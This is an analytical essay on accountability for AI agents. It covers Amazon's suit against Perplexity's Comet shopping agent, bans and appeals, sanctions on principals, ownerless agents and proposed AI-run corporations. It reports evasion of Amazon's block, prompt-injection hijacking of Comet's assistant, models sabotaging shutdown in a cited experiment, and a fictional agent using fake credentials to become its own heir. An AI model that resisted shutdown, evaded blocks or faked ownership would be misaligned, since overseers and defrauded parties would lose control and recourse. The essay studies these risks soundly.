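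Amazon first tried to block Perplexity's agent by technical means. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under federal and Californian hacking laws. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity's shopping agent had permission from its users, but not from Amazon, to enter their accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Perplexity had to stop accessing password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, unless it appealed within a week. Perplexity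 appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, largely because of how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*) and concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers.

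The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that a company might still be liable if its own servers contacted the website directly or it had more control over the agent. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service, which may be a serious threat. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. hiQ won an appeal on hacking law, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

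On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the Assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August decision concerned only the temporary order, so the courts had not yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

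The case is a good test of whether a website can enforce a ban, but not of whether bans deter misconduct by agents. If Amazon's account is right, Perplexity responded to the block by changing the agent's software so that the agent could carry on as before. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, separates three complaints in the lawsuit: Comet's security flaws endanger its users, those users don't see Amazon's personalised shopping pages, and Comet presents itself as Chrome. Only the first resembles the reasons for banning a booking agent that steals. The appeals court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, at least on the evidence it had.

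### Banning an honest agent

Comet's security problems also show how an honest agent can end up on a ban list. Kaba's letter cites CometJacking, an attack in which a single click let an attacker take over the browser's assistant and steal data. The letter also cites a security audit in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious website and asked its user for their bank login.

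If hidden instructions on a web page make the booking agent send deposits to a stranger, the payment service should suspend it immediately, whoever is at fault, because otherwise the next traveller will lose money too. The suspension should end when the operator has fixed the weakness. If a hijacking led to a permanent ban, an unscrupulous competitor could get rid of a rival's agent by planting instructions where it was likely to read them. Chan and colleagues also suggest rollbacks, which would void or undo some of an agent's actions.

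A competitor could also file false complaints. If three complaints led to an automatic ban, the competitor would need only three accounts. Requiring proof of payment would help, but a real customer could still lie about what happened afterwards. The agent's signed messages wouldn't show whether the apartment was available when the traveller arrived.

Even without malice, a fairly accurate system can exclude more honest agents than thieves. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents steal, and an automatic detector catches 95% of the thieves and wrongly flags 2% of the honest agents. It excludes 95 thieves and 198 honest agents, so about two thirds of the bans are mistakes. If appeals cleared 90% of the banned honest agents and 10% of the banned thieves, they would reinstate about 178 honest agents and 10 thieves, leaving about 20 honest agents and 85 thieves banned.

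A ban can also cover too many agents, as when a website blocks a whole product because of one customer's fraud. Pseudonyms like those South and colleagues suggest for privacy would let the website ban only that customer, but the website would have to trust the provider not to give banned customers new pseudonyms. If the provider did give them new ones, a ban on the whole product would be easier to justify.

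Some product-wide bans aren't prompted by a particular customer's misconduct. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, while Meta had said that Muse couldn't see people's passwords. The block applied to careful and careless users alike. It also shows that a website can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself.

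### Notice, appeal and reinstatement

An operator can't contest a ban they don't understand. A useful notice would say which action broke which rule, when it happened, what the evidence is and how long the ban lasts. Platforms have some reason to be vague, because explaining how they detect fraud would help fraudsters avoid detection. But a platform could still identify the disputed action, such as a booking, without explaining how it found it.

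The notice also has to reach somebody. If the registrar doesn't know who the principal is, it could send the notice to the agent's own address, though a hijacked agent might not pass it on. An anonymous operator could sign an appeal with the agent's private key to show control of the agent without revealing a name, but anyone who had stolen the key could do the same.

Whoever hears the appeal should be independent of both the accuser and the platform, and would need the agent's logs. Operators would have to keep logs that they can't quietly edit. An appeal can take weeks, and an honest business might fail in that time, so a platform could let the agent continue under restrictions when the evidence is unclear. For example, the booking agent could keep taking bookings while the platform held the deposits.

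Reinstatement has to spread as widely as the ban did. This is easy with short-lived credentials, since the registrar just issues a new one. With ban lists, a service that copied the ban months ago may never check for a correction. Under an ostracism scheme, services also have a reason to be slow to readmit an agent, because they face punishment for accepting a banned agent but not for refusing an innocent one. A fair scheme would need to penalize services for ignoring reinstatements too.

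### The power of those who keep the lists

A platform that can block misbehaving agents can also block agents that compete with it. According to PPC Land, Amazon and Shopify together control more than half of US e-commerce, and they block AI agents to protect their advertising businesses and their control over how shoppers find products. Even a well-behaved agent is a problem for a company that sells kettle ads if it goes straight to the cheapest kettle. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

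The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, thinks websites need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they should. The Knight Institute and two civil liberties groups warned in a brief, described in the Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

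An independent registrar could decide who has committed fraud, while each shop remained free to choose its business partners. A shop that didn't want shopping agents would then have to say so, and other shops wouldn't treat its decision as evidence of misconduct. But if every payment network followed the registrar's list, the registrar could be more powerful than Amazon, because an agent that Amazon rejects can still shop at other stores. Published rules and outside appeals would matter most for such a list.

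### When a replacement is ready

Blocking an agent works without deterrence when nobody is trying to get around the block. If a guesthouse's booking agent malfunctions or an outsider hijacks it, an honest owner won't want to start an identical copy, so blocking the agent ends the harm.

A ban's effect on a dishonest operator depends on how long the operator takes to replace the banned agent compared with how long the replacement runs before it is caught. Suppose each new agent steals for three weeks before somebody bans it. If the operator can replace it in an hour, bans stop the thefts for one hour in 505, or 0.2% of the time. If a replacement needs a payment account that takes three weeks to open, the figure rises to half. If the operator can't get another account at all, the thefts stop for good. But an operator who already has a second account ready loses almost no time.

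For an ownerless agent, the replacement would have to come from the agent itself or from another agent. If the ownerless agent can't receive money, it eventually can't pay for its servers and stops running, whether or not it cares about its future. If it has already paid for a copy with a separate account, the ban has to cover that account too.

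## Who bears the sanction in the end?

If every payment network refuses the booking agent, the guesthouse loses its booking fees and the software firm may lose a client. The agent loses nothing that belonged to it, because the money and the customers were the guesthouse's. This leads to what one might call the relocation argument, since it moves the sanction from the agent to the people behind it:

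1. A sanction disciplines a party only if that party loses something and can change the conduct.
2. An agent has nothing of its own to lose.
3. Its principal does have something to lose, and can change the agent.
4. So identifiers and records discipline principals, not agents.

### How well do the premises hold up?

Discipline requires both a loss and the power to change something, but the party that bears the loss may not be the one with that power. If a guesthouse rents its booking agent from a software firm, the guesthouse loses bookings when the agent gets bad reviews, but only the firm can rewrite the agent's instructions. The guesthouse can still put pressure on the firm if it can switch to another one. If it has signed a three-year contract, or if every booking agent on the market comes from the same firm, the guesthouse bears the losses from the firm's mistakes without being able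 to apply that pressure.

A sanction can get in the way of an agent's goal even though the agent owns nothing, much as a salesperson can care about a target even though the revenue belongs to the company. The models in the gossip experiments had such a goal, but it came from the prompt, and an operator can delete it. So whether a sanction influences the agent depends largely on the people who run it. Owners have a reason to add "protect our rating" to the instructions only if they fear bad reviews. If they add it, the sanction works on both the owner and the agent.

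The premise about principals is the least reliable because any of its assumptions can be false. It assumes that there is a principal, that others can find them, that they have something to lose, and that they control the agent.

### Does it matter who feels the pressure?

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion isn't obviously an objection to identifiers and records. Travellers want their deposits to be safe, and the deposits are safe if the owner fixes the agent out of fear for the business. In one respect agents are even easier to correct than employees, because a company has to persuade or train its staff but can rewrite an agent's instructions and apply the change to every copy overnight.

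Arbel and colleagues would reply that a principal often can't foresee what an agent will do. But an owner can guard against theft without foreseeing a particular one, by choosing a model with a better record, limiting how much money the agent can move, or checking a sample of its bookings. Records also make misconduct easier to foresee. An owner whose agent received twelve complaints in March can't plausibly claim that similar misconduct in June was unforeseeable.

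That leaves misconduct that nobody has seen before, and harm that an agent does faster than anyone can react. In these cases, relocation has a real cost. A human employee whose boss tells them to keep the deposits might refuse for fear of prison, so the law can deter two people. If only the owner fears the sanction, there is just one person to deter, and that person may be asleep when the agent acts. (A model may refuse because of its training, but then its record isn't the reason.)

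### Four booking agents

How much the principal can be relied on varies a lot. The table applies the argument to four versions of the booking agent.

| Whose agent? | Who loses? | Who could change the agent? | Would its conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's | The hobbyist, but not much unless others learn their name | The hobbyist | Probably, if the hobbyist is identifiable, though they may just switch it off |
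| One of a large company's thousands | The company, if complaints affect its other agents too | The company's engineers | Probably, if the company would lose more than the repair costs |
| Nobody's, as far as anyone knows, and it controls its own funds | No known person, but the agent has less money to run on | Perhaps only the agent itself | Only if its goal depends on the money and it connects the loss with its conduct |
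| A principal's who has no assets | The principal, who loses future business but can't pay damages | The principal | Yes, if starting again under a new name is slow enough |

A hobbyist who books flats for friends of friends has little income to lose, so a low rating won't matter much. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, reacted to public anger by telling the agent to act more professionally. So criticism can reach an operator without an identifier if the agent passes it on. But the operator, who was anonymous, suffered no penalty and kept the agent running. Linking the agent to their real name would have put their reputation at risk.

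Whether a large company bears the sanction depends on how many of its agents share a reputation record. Suppose a company runs 2,000 booking agents that each bring in $500 a month, and fixing a flaw in all of them costs $50,000. If each agent has its own record and one gets bad reviews, the company can retire that agent, move its customers to another, and lose almost nothing. If all 2,000 share one record and the reviews reduce bookings by 5%, the company loses $50,000 a month, so the repair pays for itself in a month.

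### How a company's reputation reaches people

Like AI agents, companies have no feelings, but they protect their reputations because the people behind them have something to lose. An agent's reputation can work about as well as a company's if there are people behind the agent who also have something to lose.

Even in a company, the sanction may not reach the person responsible. Suppose a manager earns a bonus for this quarter's revenue and sets up the booking agent so that it skips reservations. By the time the complaints arrive, the manager has spent the bonus and moved to another company. The shareholders bear the loss. The bad reviews lead the manager's successor to repair the agent, but the prospect of them wouldn't have deterred the manager who set it up.

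An agent's identifier can help sanction the person responsible if it comes with a record of who approved which configuration. The company could then reclaim that person's bonus, or a future employer could ask about the approval. A rating alone shows only that travellers were unhappy with the agent.

Fraud in a company usually needs the cooperation of several employees, any of whom might report it to protect themselves. If identical agents do all the work, the manager needs nobody's cooperation, so deterring fraud depends more on what the manager personally stands to lose.

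### When the principal can't pay

In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. He called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of hijacking the booking agent this year and stealing $5,000 in deposits. The owner can pay $200 to have the agent tested and monitored, which reduces the chance to 2%.

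The $200 precaution is worth its price because it lowers the expected loss from $500 to $100. An owner who would have to repay the full $5,000 will buy it. But an owner with only $1,000 can't lose more than that, so reducing the chance of the loss by 8 percentage points saves them only $80 on average, and they won't buy it. The precaution is worth buying only for an owner with more than $2,500 to lose. Tracing the agent to a poorer owner identifies a defendant but doesn't give that owner enough reason to take the precaution.

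Damage to reputation can penalize some owners whom lawsuits can't, because customers can withhold future fees even from an owner who has no money now. In the earlier calculation, the booking business was worth about $10,000 in future fees. If a hijacking ruins the agent's name and a new name takes six months to become profitable, the owner loses about $2,650 of this, which is just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. If the new name takes only five months, the loss is about $2,260 and the owner won't take the precaution.

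Deliberate theft needs a longer wait (13 months in the same example), because the owner keeps the money. A stake would help in both cases, but an owner with no assets can't put one up.

Some principals deliberately keep few assets. A wealthy operator could register the booking agent to a company that owns nothing else and take out the profits every week. Arbel and colleagues point out that people already hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries, and expect AIs to obscure who is involved in a similar way, by multiplying entities. A registry that verified the company's name would be accurate, but wouldn't lead to the operator's money. So it matters whether the agent's identifier links to the company that formally owns it or to the person who receives its profits.

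### Blamed without control

Hu and colleagues expect sanctions on the principal to work less and less well, a process they call principal erosion. It has three levels. At the first, somebody identifiable runs the agent and can be held responsible for it, as with most AI services today. At the second, the agent delegates to other agents, and the human becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. At the third, there is no principal left to punish.

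Suppose the guesthouse has its night receptionist approve everything the booking agent does. Approving 400 confirmations in an eight-hour shift leaves 72 seconds for each, even with no guests to look after. When a deposit disappears, the log shows that the receptionist approved the transaction. The guesthouse fires them, hires somebody else and keeps the agent as it is. The sanction is severe, but it falls on someone who couldn't have changed the agent, so it doesn't prevent the next theft.

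Identifiers can make it more likely that the sanction falls on someone with little control over the agent. If every agent needs a verified human sponsor, a company has a reason to name a junior employee. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* makes a similar point about straw principals, who are identifiable legal persons but not the ones responsible. A better record would also name whoever chose the agent's model, set its spending limit and decided how many approvals the sponsor handles per shift. An investigator could then see if a sponsor, such as a receptionist approving the agent's payments, had no realistic chance of catching a theft.

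However, long chains of delegation don't always weaken control. If the booking agent creates ten sub-agents, the owner may not know what each one does but can still lower the spending limit for all of them. A sub-agent whose identifier links to its parent can also be traced to the parent's owner, so Hu and colleagues aren't necessarily right to include agents created by other agents among those without a principal.

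### How common are ownerless agents?

Hu and colleagues say that agents are trending towards the second and third levels, but give no count. They also say that self-sustaining agents already exist on blockchains. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that works without supervision, earns and spends its own money, can move or copy itself to avoid being shut down, and adapts when conditions change. As of April 2026, they knew of no agent that fully met this definition.

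Some AI agents already have partial control over money. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The agents on Spore.fun, a project that began in 2024, have their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successors. But people are still involved in important decisions. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who hold a parent agent's tokens vote on what its child agents should be like and do.

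One of the main obstacles for an agent is paying its own bills. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some set-ups, or $168 for a week of continuous work, and an agent that earned about $200 in a week after writing more than 2,000 blog posts. If the blogging agent had used that model, it would have had about $32 left for everything else. In a 2025 test, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects, but models have improved a lot since, so this obstacle is probably shrinking.

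Nobody seems to have published a count of ownerless agents, and making one would be difficult because a blockchain registry shows which wallet controls an agent, but not whether the agent has a hidden owner or none at all. So the many anonymous registrations under ERC-8004 aren't evidence of many ownerless agents. In ordinary business, an agent usually acts for somebody. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes the legal principal as still being a person or an institution.

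Even a self-funding agent may earn money for somebody. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the earnings. The agent's copies can each keep what they earn, they can share one wallet with the developer, or they can pay the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want to make money. In those cases, an investigator who can follow the payments still has somebody to sanction.

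### How an agent loses its owner

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how an agent could become ownerless without anybody intending it. (Botao Amber Hu also co-wrote the paper on principal erosion.) The owner might die or lose the key that controls the agent, or the agent might belong to an online collective whose members have stopped taking part. Nothing on the blockchain would show that the agent no longer had an owner. It would keep working until it ran out of money, and anyone could revive it later by sending it more.

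Their paper is design fiction, so it isn't evidence that this happens often. It presents an imaginary technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting then look for ways around their own rule. In the strongest attack, an agent buys false identity credentials, hires people to pass the face scans, and registers the invented person as its heir. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to the invented person, so the agent in effect inherits itself, and its paperwork is all in order.

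A rule that every agent must have an owner could produce registered owners who have no control over their agents. A better test is whether the registered person can stop the agent, which a registry could check from time to time, for example by having them pause it for a minute. Someone the agent hired to register as its owner could also pass this test, but the agent would have to keep paying them and give them the power to pause it.

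If an ownerless agent steals deposits, Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the services around it, such as companies that issue digital dollars and can freeze them. Qu and colleagues likewise suggest freezing or seizing the agent's funds, while still holding people liable if they substantially helped to launch the agent or profit from it. Seizing the money would limit what the agent can do, whether or not the threat of losing it deters the agent.

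### A corporation run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues think property can deter an AI. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to provide both thin identity (the link to a human) and thick identity (a lasting agent with coherent goals). Like any company, an A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Humans would own it and AIs would run it.

When somebody founds an A-corp, one AI receives a secret key that gives it full control. That AI can give sub-agents limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry stores the matching public keys and the names of the owners, so a bank can check whether an AI may act for the A-corp. Anything an AI does with valid permission counts as an act of the A-corp, so the A-corp can't defend itself by blaming a sub-agent.

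This provides thin identity fairly directly, since each A-corp has registered human owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself:

1. Whatever goals an AI has, it needs resources to pursue them, above all computing power.
2. It can hold those resources only through an A-corp.
3. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take some of its property.
4. The AI in charge then has less to spend on its goals, so it has a reason to prevent harm.
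5. It also has a reason to share control only with AIs that have similar goals, since others might waste the money or get the A-corp sued.
6. A-corps that share control carelessly go bankrupt, and those that remain behave like agents with stable goals.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to settle whether seventeen copies of a model are one agent or seventeen. If they all act through one A-corp, they all depend on the same bank account.

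### Does owning property give the AI something to lose?

Losing money matters to an AI that has plans for it, but the human owner can take the money away. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might withdraw everything and close the A-corp. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead let the AI use some of the property for its own purposes, as a kind of salary. The AI's share would then depend on the owner's generosity, much as an agent's concern for its rating depends on its instructions.

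If the AI's goal is only to make money for the owner, a fine interferes with that goal. That could be enough to deter the AI, provided it looks far enough ahead. An AI instructed to maximise this week's deposits has no reason to protect what the A-corp might own next year.

An A-corp can also be judgment-proof. Arbel and colleagues would give its owners limited liability, so they would normally lose only what they had invested. In the hijacking example, an A-corp with $1,000 and no valuable future business would have too little to lose for the $200 precaution to be worth buying. Courts can sometimes hold owners personally liable if they leave a company with too little money. The sanction would then fall on the human owner, who would have a reason to leave more money in the A-corp or to instruct the AI to be more careful.

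Copies can also make sanctions less effective. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins who are both happy as long as either of them succeeds. Punishing one twin won't deter them if the other keeps the profits. The same could happen on Spore.fun, where an agent "dies" if the total value of its tokens falls too far, and its remaining money goes back to its parent. An agent that wanted its whole family to prosper might lose very little by dying, even though one that cared only about its own survival would lose everything.

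Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which models sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those that did resisted more often when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. A penalty that leaves other copies and their money untouched may therefore have less effect. If all the copies belong to one A-corp, a court can reach all their property at once. But this doesn't help if a copy has found another human to set up a second A-corp.

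Bankruptcy isn't a very reliable way to select honest A-corps either. It removes those that lose money, including through lawsuits. An A-corp that steals deposits from travellers who never complain would do better than an honest one. Like a reputation system, the scheme depends on somebody noticing the theft and proving it.

Hu and colleagues welcome the proposal, but say that it changes who is liable without making the agent accountable for its reputation. This criticism seems too strong for an AI that manages money over several years and can lose it through misconduct, but it is fair for an A-corp whose owner withdraws the profits every week. No A-corp exists yet, so there is no evidence about which kind would be more common.

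The proposal would also do little to discipline agents that really have no owner, because every A-corp must have one. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require A-corps for AIs that deal with the public, and to make businesses check that these AIs have them. An ownerless agent would then struggle to find trading partners, so the rules would exclude it rather than deter it.

### Does a score take the blame?

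So far, relocation has meant that sanctions aimed at an agent fall on its principal. Hu and colleagues also worry about the reverse, arguing that a reputation system moves responsibility from operators, whom governments could regulate, to a score for which nobody is accountable. They add that a working rating page may look like oversight and so reduce demand for stricter rules.

A traveller who loses a deposit might leave one star and feel that they have done their part. The platform could reply that the agent's rating was visible and that the traveller chose to book. If an operator runs 50 agents and each has two complaints, none of them looks particularly bad, and people might not notice that the operator has 100 complaints. The operator could also retire the worst agent and announce that the problem is solved.

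Hu and colleagues present no evidence that agent scores have had this effect. A bad rating doesn't cancel anyone's legal duties, and a dated list of complaints can help a traveller who sues. Much depends on where the platform lists the complaints. If all 100 appear under the operator's name, the score directs attention to the operator.

An open blockchain registry may not name the person or company responsible for an agent. A traveller cheated by such an agent can then complain only through its reputation score. Removing the score wouldn't help, because the traveller still wouldn't know whom to sue.
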